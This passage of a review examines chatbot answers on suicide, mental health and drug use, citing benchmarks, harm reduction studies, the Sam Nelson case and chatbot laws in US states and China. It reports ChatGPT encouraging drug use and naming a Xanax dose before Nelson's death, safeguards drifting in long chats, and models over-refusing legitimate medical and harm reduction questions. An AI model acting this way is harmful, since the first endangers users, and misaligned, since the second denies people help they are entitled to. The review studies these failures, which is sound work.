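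The number of people who see a bad answer also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combined weaknesses in models' answers to American adolescents in crisis with estimates of how many would encounter them, much as the formula for total harm does. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times as much potential for harm as Claude Sonnet 5 in scenarios involving a suicide attempt. The estimate uses rough proxies for use and does not count people who were hurt, but it is a reason to fix widely used models first, even if a less popular one gives worse answers.

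### Medical and drug questions

Most safety tests measure the dangerous things a model says but not the useful things it leaves out. Gringras, a physician, scored six models on both, using 60 medical scenarios. In one, a patient has taken Xanax daily for three years and their psychiatrist has retired. They have ten days of pills left and a six-week wait to see a new psychiatrist. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned of this, listed emergency signs and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, but it refused to give a tapering schedule in all five graded answers. It gave one every time when the question came from a psychiatrist.

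Claude's refusal can be defended. Ten days is too short for a safe taper, even according to the benchmark's reference answer, so the patient mainly needed more medication, and Claude suggested several ways to get it.

In a subset of the scenarios, though, Gringras found that five of the models gave patients 69% of the critical steps that safety training tends to discourage, and gave doctors 82%. For other critical steps, the figures were 71% and 73%.

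The size of this gap depends on which AI model grades the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 graded these answers, including its own. When a Google model graded the main set, the overall gap was smaller and came largely from Llama 4, and two other AI graders found gaps that could be due to chance. The doctors' questions also differed from the patients' in wording and detail, so the models may have responded to those differences as well as to the job title.

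A chatbot that gives doctors more information is easy to exploit because it cannot check who is typing. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested answers to questions about eating disorders. It found that false claims of professional authority made the model Qwen much more compliant, while Gemma still mostly refused. It also identified partial refusals as a rare but clinically important form of unsafe compliance.

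In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models refused about 91% of harmful prompts about suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of those seeking specialised advice, a category that includes medical questions. These rates do not show how often models refuse ordinary users, whose questions are usually less extreme.

In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 12 questions about safer injecting. Most were about wheel filters, which remove particles and bacteria from crushed tablets before injection. Addiction specialists on the team helped check the answers against advice from harm reduction services.

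| Chatbot | Share of available points | Explained how to use a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Yes |
| ChatGPT-4o | 77% | Yes, with steps missing |
| DeepSeek R1 (a distilled version) | 22% | No, refused |
| Llama 4 | 18% | No, refused |

DeepSeek R1 also discouraged the use of filters, wrongly associating them with infections and overdoses. A user who believed this might have injected without a filter, so the cautious-sounding answer could have done more harm than a refusal. ChatGPT also made mistakes, including recommending a syringe too small for many tablets. Choo and colleagues tested the models in July 2025 and asked no follow-up questions, so the scores describe first answers from older systems.

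### What a refusal does to the user

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Both groups saw examples of refusals and rated their effects close to neutral on average. They expected a worse effect in the first few hours than over the following weeks or months. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so the ratings may be harsher than typical refusals deserve.

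The researchers also interviewed six users and ten professionals. When one user remarked that alcohol made him more tired than it had when he was young, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He felt that it was no longer on his side. Another user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow.

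A third user switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, a single example of displacement between general-purpose chatbots.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose that a chatbot's sudden refusal can harm a user who is already distressed, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue that people who confide in a chatbot can come to feel safe with it. If it then switches to a scripted warning, these users may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help from anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without preparing the patient, which professional ethics forbids.

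They present the idea as a hypothesis. Their evidence is mainly users' complaints, including an anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote, and research on relationships between people. Some of what they describe could be distress that the user brought to the conversation.

They propose a refusal in stages. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. In a crisis, it would acknowledge the person's distress, say in plain language that a safety rule restricts the topic, and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. *PsychoSafe* (2026) similarly treats refusal as a way to support the user and provides example refusals for subjects such as self-harm and substance use.

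A gentler refusal might stop someone from leaving in anger, but it might also keep them talking to the chatbot when they should be calling an ambulance. Ni and Yang's version of such a refusal matches the user's emotional intensity and invites them to return. This could strengthen their attachment to the chatbot, as the friendlier chatbots did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

### The community helper proposal

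*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes modelling chatbots on community helpers, the teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians who are trained to notice a crisis, calm the person and connect them with care. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about the level of risk, keep talking while it made a referral, and look for a next step the person could take. It might help them rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would also tell them that trained people are more reliable than AI.

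Kaveladze and colleagues argue that companies favour templated hotline messages because they limit liability. Such a message may feel like a dismissal to a teenager confiding in someone for the first time. They restrict their proposal to adults and older adolescents, and want stricter safeguards for younger children. Several of the researchers work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention.

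The proposal would address the failure that Nepal and colleagues found, since a community helper's job includes asking what stands in the way of getting help. But nobody has tested a chatbot built this way against one that gives a hotline number. Nepal and colleagues also report that, in human services, programmes that promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes towards it but have not, on average, led more of them to seek help.

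### Sam Nelson and the pharmacist analogy

ChatGPT first answered Sam Nelson, in November 2023, with a refusal and a referral. Its answers became more specific over the next 18 months, and Filter reports that it once wrote "Hell yes, let's go full trippy mode" before encouraging him to take more cough syrup next time. In the 40 hours of chat logs that his mother later reviewed, Nelson had come to regard ChatGPT as his best friend.

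Shortly after midnight on 31 May 2025, Nelson asked ChatGPT whether Xanax would relieve the nausea he felt after taking kratom. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous, but then suggested how much Xanax to take if the symptoms felt intense. It also offered further help, including with adding another medicine. Nelson, who was 19, died within hours. The day before his mother found him, he had gone to a clinic and agreed to a treatment plan. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

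The answer did nothing to lower the danger, since no amount of Xanax was safe with what Nelson had already taken. It could be mistaken for harm reduction because it began with a warning, but the warning may have made the advice more harmful by implying that the amount ChatGPT named already accounted for the risk.

American pharmacy law offers one standard for judging such answers. Courts once treated pharmacists as little more than suppliers of pills, but have gradually given them duties towards their customers. In 1994, Indiana's Supreme Court ruled that pharmacists must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when a customer uses it up unreasonably fast. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy must warn a customer about a drug if its records show that she is allergic to it. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), Massachusetts's highest court held that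 a pharmacy that chooses to give safety information must make it complete.

The judges never mentioned harm reduction, but their rulings assume that people will take the drugs and try to make that safer. Applied to chatbots, the analogy yields five principles:

- Refuse requests that carry an acute risk, such as how much of a dangerous combination to take, without refusing the whole subject.
- Give accurate information about interactions, overdose symptoms and safer use.
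- Warn without judging, and tell the user where to get help.
- Keep only the data needed for immediate safety, because people who fear exposure may not ask.
- Be open about being an AI and about what it cannot assess.

ChatGPT gave Nelson a dose, did not direct him to medical care and did not explain that an AI could not judge his condition. An answer that followed the principles would have refused to give a dose and explained that the two drugs strengthen each other's effects and can suppress breathing. It would also have told him that his nausea might be a sign that he needed medical attention, and given him the number for Poison Control.

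The analogy is imperfect because a pharmacist usually dispenses a drug that a doctor has chosen for the patient and can phone that doctor with a question, whereas ChatGPT had only what Nelson typed. The wider argument also depends on the claim that harm reduction services consistently save lives without increasing drug use, but Packham's findings on needle exchanges and opioid deaths make the record less consistent.

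### Where refused users go

As of 2026, no published study had measured how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where refused users go afterwards, or whether refusals lead to better or worse outcomes than harm reduction answers. People who favour answering drug questions often assume that refused users will turn to worse sources, such as Reddit, TikTok or a friend who knows no pharmacology.

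Choo and colleagues have since filled a small part of the first gap, for four older models and a narrow set of questions. Tang and colleagues' interviews include a few anecdotes about where people go. The question about outcomes remains unanswered, because no experiment has randomly assigned users at risk to different kinds of answer and followed what they did next. The case for limited help therefore rests on reasoning and on analogy with other harm reduction services.

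A company could fill much of this gap without withholding care from anyone. It could first invite users to take part in a study. When a participant turned down a referral, the chatbot could randomly either repeat the crisis number or ask what made calling difficult, if clinicians considered both responses acceptable. A day later, it could ask whether the participant had contacted anyone. Some participants would not reply, and those in the most trouble might be the least likely to respond. Even so, partial results would be better evidence about users than another scripted conversation.

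### The case against relying on a chatbot

A chatbot cannot see that someone is drowsy or breathing slowly, and it can be wrong while sounding expert. Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health told Filter about a study in which clinicians rated AI answers to questions from Reddit recovery forums. The clinicians often found the answers warm and of high quality, but some answers endorsed detoxing at home in cases that needed medical supervision, and others gave incorrect helplines.

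Panellists in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini are good at referring people to help, but that chatbots should not attempt crisis intervention themselves. On this view, a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user by quickly handing them over to a person.

Supporters of limited help reply that a chatbot should be compared with whatever help the user would otherwise have, which at two in the morning may be none. That is the right comparison, but the chatbot is not necessarily better. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used AI models for medical questions did no better than a control group, although the models on their own identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. A model's knowledge may be of little use if the person leaves out an important detail or misunderstands the reply.

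Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that its updated model is more than 95% reliable in longer exchanges. Testing the model on such exchanges may still miss a change as gradual as the one in ChatGPT's answers to Nelson over a year and a half.

The National Academy of Medicine's panellists suggested limiting the length of conversations or resetting the chatbot's memory every day. A daily reset might prevent some of that drift, but it would also erase the shared history that people value in a companion and the pattern of rising drug use that a pharmacist would have a duty to notice. A chatbot could keep a short safety record and delete the rest, but users who want privacy might object most to that record.

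Drugbot, a more specialised chatbot from the British harm reduction charity Cranstoun and the digital health company Substancy, avoids some of these difficulties. It gives no independent guidance on medical detox, avoids questions about buying or making drugs, and directs people to human services if they mention signs of an overdose, a wound or injecting for the first time. Filter's account of Drugbot includes no figures on whether users came to less harm. People would also have to know that Drugbot existed and choose to open it, whereas Nelson asked the chatbot he already used for homework.

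## Laws and company rules, sorted by approach

Legislators in 37 American states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most of the resulting laws ban something and set limits on use or safety rules for what remains legal.

| Rule | What it bans | Limits on use | Safer use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on emotional AI | Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Minor mode with time limits, parental controls | Crisis intervention, break reminders, no inducing dependence | In force since 15 July 2026 |
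| Federal GUARD Act | AI companions for minors | Age checks | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| Connecticut | Companions capable of certain harms, for minors | Little beyond the ban | Disclosure, crisis protocol | Starts in 2027 |
| New York S9051B | Twelve features, for minors and users of unchecked age | Age checks | Bans on flattery and encouraging secrecy | Starts 1 January 2027 |
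| Illinois | AI therapy with clients | None | None | Passed in 2025 |
| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Sexually explicit material for minors | Time limits for minors | Crisis protocol, break reminders, audits | SB 243 in force since January 2026; SB 1119 signed September 2026 |
| Oregon | Some manipulative tactics, for minors | Parental controls | Further intervention for users who stay at risk | Starts 1 January 2027 |

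### Bans on companions for minors

China has the simplest ban. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service built around continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins lists fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that harm someone's life or health. A fine that size is trivial for ByteDance, whose Doubao app had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Regulators can also shut a service down, which is a much stronger threat.

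The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to its sponsor's announcement, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor lists no vote by the full Senate, and the latest action it shows is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 11 May. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

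The committee narrowed the bill but raised the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. The original version would have frozen every existing chatbot account until the user proved their age, including accounts used only for work. The amended version would freeze only accounts with AI companions, which it defines as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship and either respond to emotional disclosures, show affection or present themselves as a lasting character. This definition could still include a general assistant whose user regularly confides in it. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups have criticised the bill's language as too broad.

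Connecticut's law comes close to banning AI companions for minors. From 2027, companies may not offer a minor a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). A company can make harmful replies rare but can hardly promise that a language model is incapable of them. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test, objecting that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products (quoted in a California Legislature analysis).

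### New York's ban on features

New York's new law bans certain chatbot features rather than whole products. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. Eight involve imitating a person or a relationship. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it has feelings, claim to be the user's friend, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about emotions. The other four involve sexual material, promoting suicide or drug use, encouraging users to keep secrets or avoid help, and putting engagement ahead of safety.

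The law covers almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, which avoids the gap left by rules for companion apps alone. A teenager could still use ChatGPT for homework but not as a friend, much as Zittrain and a colleague proposed. The law also affects adults, because companies must withhold the twelve features from anyone whose age they have not checked. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000.

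Two of the twelve prohibitions could make a chatbot less safe. One stops it from using anything it learned about a user's health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would weaken the sense of a continuing relationship, but it could also prevent a chatbot from considering that a 17-year-old had mentioned suicide the week before. The other bars output that "facilitates" unlawful drug use. That wording should allow a list of overdose symptoms, but a cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to explain how to filter an injection.

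*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country. It also quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that several categories are broad or undefined and asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, The Business Council of New York State argued that an earlier version would in effect have banned minors from general-purpose tools. The final text exempts tools for research or technical help only if they cannot respond on other subjects, so it does not exempt general-purpose assistants. Companies will have to build a version for minors or turn them away, and turning them away may be cheaper.

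### Bans on AI therapy

In 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from any therapeutic communication with therapy clients, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Nevada and Utah passed laws on mental health chatbots the same year, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. These laws also cover adults, unlike the companion bans.

Many of these laws bar companies from presenting a chatbot as a therapist or a provider of professional mental health care. This could stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a clinician, but it does little about the many users who bring their problems to a general assistant that never claimed to be one. Therabot, which produced the clearest benefits in the AI trials, was built openly for treatment. Depending on their exceptions, the laws could therefore be harder on a supervised therapy chatbot than on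 an unsupervised companion that offers similar comfort without calling it therapy.

### Time limits, minor modes and parental controls

California limited minors' use of companion chatbots rather than banning it. SB 1119, named after Adam Raine and signed by Newsom on 10 September 2026, caps the time minors can spend with these chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act can face legal liability. OpenAI supported the bill. California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January, unless their text sets another date.

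China requires a "minor mode" with time limits and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Berkane and colleagues found that parents often miss a child's use of chatbots for emotional support, and the summaries might help them notice it. But a teenager who knows that a parent will read a summary may confide less in the chatbot.

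A minor mode works only if someone turns it on. Just Security found that the privacy policy of Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, still left this largely to the user or a guardian on the day China's rules took effect. When on, the mode removed every character except a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor, which was in effect a ban for a child who wanted company.

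OpenAI has a similar system for ChatGPT. It may place users it judges to be under 18 in a version that restricts romantic role-play and graphic content. If a teenager seems to be in acute distress, OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers may notify a linked parent or, in rare cases, the police.

Congress is considering several versions of parental control. The House passed the KIDS Act, which would require such controls for chatbots, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A Senate committee then approved four bills, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, whose sponsor wants to address children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.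 In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the CHATBOT Act because it would impose the same controls on every household with a teenager.

A federal law could also cancel much of what the states have done. The KIDS Act and the GUARD Act would both let states keep stricter rules. But according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026 that would override state AI laws and, in exchange, impose a duty of care on AI companies.

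### Age checks and privacy

A rule that protects only minors requires companies to know who is a minor. Most state companion laws apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado and Georgia also require reasonable efforts to estimate age, Georgia only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. New York and the GUARD Act do not let a company rely on a user's word that they are an adult.

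Civil liberties groups object that this makes everyone give up privacy to protect some. Mullin, quoted in Roll Call, argues that even a law that does not mention age checks can force companies to make them, because a company that might be liable for harm to teenagers has to find out which users are teenagers. He expects companies to use driving licences, passports, face scans and analysis of users' activity. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, adds that the US Constitution does not allow the government to redesign the places where people speak. Ambrose also considers age verification ineffective.

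The objection is especially strong for chatbots because of what people tell them. Someone may be willing to show ID to buy alcohol, but not to a company that also holds a record of their suicidal thoughts. An adult who refuses could lose a source of help or move to a service that doesn't ask for ID, as many people did when American states required age checks for pornography.

Supporters reply that companies can check age without learning who someone is. Common Sense Media calls for "privacy-protective age assurance" in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. The New York law requires companies to offer at least one method that does not use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They may use the information only to check age, and must delete it immediately unless another law requires them to keep it. The amended GUARD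 Act would let companies rely on a check that a bank, app store or phone maker has already done, and would forbid them to sell or share the data.

These safeguards address concerns about identity documents better than concerns about mistakes. A face scan that misjudges a 19-year-old as 17 would cut off an adult the law was not meant to restrict. The GUARD Act also requires companies to recheck users' ages periodically, which gives them a reason to keep some of the data. Strict identification would not end evasion either, since Chinese children can register with an adult's phone or identity number.

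### Disclosure and crisis protocols

The most common rules leave the product on the market for everyone. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, counted twelve state companion laws in September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. Their count came before New York passed its second law.

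All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Washington's goes furthest because it requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Disclosure should help people who are confused about what they are talking to, but many of the people who grieved for AI companions had known all along that the companions were artificial.

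All twelve also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. New York's original law has required one since 5 November 2025, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that violators can be fined up to $15,000 a day and that the fines help fund suicide prevention. Some states extend the protocol to eating disorders, violence or severe emotional crises.

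Chatbots already refer users to crisis resources almost every time. Deciding what to do when a user turns the referral down is harder, and Oregon's law is the clearest attempt to address this. If someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must provide "additional intervention" designed using clinical best practice. Colorado and Georgia also require procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis, but without that clinical standard.

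Oregon's law does not specify what the additional intervention should be. A chatbot might comply by asking what makes calling a hotline difficult, or by repeating the hotline message more insistently. Nepal and colleagues found that leading chatbots differ greatly on this point, so the law could change their behaviour if the state's regulators or courts decide that repetition is not enough. Clinicians will have to set the standard without evidence from chatbot trials.

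China and California both turn to people the user knows. Chinese companies must contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone's life is in danger, whatever the user's age. An earlier draft would also have required a human employee to take over the conversation. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) report legal scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Alerting a parent carries some of the same risk, particularly when a teenager's distress is about that parent.

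### Manipulative design and audits

Ten of the twelve state laws give minors extra protection. The exceptions are New York's original law and Rhode Island's. The ten laws generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards for heavier use, and manipulation such as discouraging a child from asking adults for help. Oregon and Washington also ban messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it.

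American adults get much less protection from these tactics. Just Security notes that the United States has no law comparable to China's rule against inducing emotional dependence in users of any age. Chinese companies must also let all users leave a conversation easily and may not keep them talking once they ask to stop. Such rules take away nothing users are likely to miss. China's broader ban on "excessively catering to users" is much harder to apply, since warmth that comforts one person may make another dependent.

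The effect of these laws depends partly on which products they cover. Five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, use a definition broad enough to cover most general chatbots, while most of the others cover only chatbots that act like people and sustain a relationship. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been pressing legislators for wording that would exempt some of their main products.

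California's SB 1119 now requires companies to prove that they comply by assessing the risks to children every year and submitting to an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The audit reports stay confidential, which may encourage companies to be frank with their auditors but also keeps researchers and parents from comparing products.

Chinese companies must file a safety assessment before launching an emotional AI service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must confirm the filing before listing an app. The assessment covers eight areas, including how long people use the service and how it responds to a crisis. Just Security points out that the eight areas do not include emotional dependence, the risk that prompted the rules.

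### Do break reminders and time limits work?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a break reminder makes people stop using a chatbot or whether a time limit leaves them better off. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that neither China's approach nor California's had been tested at scale.

The gambling trials give little reason to expect much from messages people can ignore. Chatbot reminders also come late. Under California's SB 243, minors get one after three hours, and users in China get one after two hours of continuous use. Only the heaviest users will ever see a reminder, and someone who has twenty short conversations in a day may not see one.

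The original GUARD Act would have required chatbots to remind all users every 30 minutes that they were talking to an AI. The committee dropped the repeated reminders and kept only the notice at the start of each conversation. More frequent reminders would reach more people, but users might learn to dismiss them without reading them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Binding time limits are more likely to work because users cannot click past them. But users can still evade them, as with China's limits on gaming. No study measured the effect of the daily cap that Character.AI imposed on minors before its ban.

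Companies could test reminders cheaply. A company could randomly assign users to see them after 30 minutes, one hour or three hours, then compare how soon people stopped, how soon they came back and how they slept. Researchers could also use California's new time limits for minors as a natural experiment, comparing teenagers there with those in states without such limits. They would need to start collecting data before the limits take effect.

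### What the laws owe to people already attached

China is unusual in having rules for the end of a service. Companies must notify users in advance, or publish a notice promptly if that is impossible, and must let them copy their chat history. Latham & Watkins mention no minimum notice period. ByteDance and Alibaba gave users ten days' notice before closing the custom characters on Doubao and Qwen. ByteDance also directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its products.

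None of the four requirements that Tobey and colleagues found across the American state laws gives users notice, a copy of past conversations or help when a companion closes. New York's feature ban has no special terms for existing users either. A teenager who has confided in a chatbot for a year could find on New Year's Day that it no longer remembers anything personal or presents itself as a friend. Similar changes upset Replika's users, although this time companies had about two months to prepare people.

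The GUARD Act would be the most abrupt. On the day it took effect, companies would freeze every companion account in the country. Adults who proved their age would regain access, but minors would not. The bill provides no gradual phase-out, no right to a copy of the conversations and no referral to other support.

Legislators have a reason not to exempt existing users, because an exemption would leave the most reliant children with a product the law treats as too dangerous for them. A taper would avoid that and give them time to adjust. The GUARD Act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, which is long enough for a taper. A company could use those months to shorten conversations gradually and help young users find other support, but the bill would not require this, and a company that earns money from their accounts has a reason to keep them as active as ever until the law takes effect.
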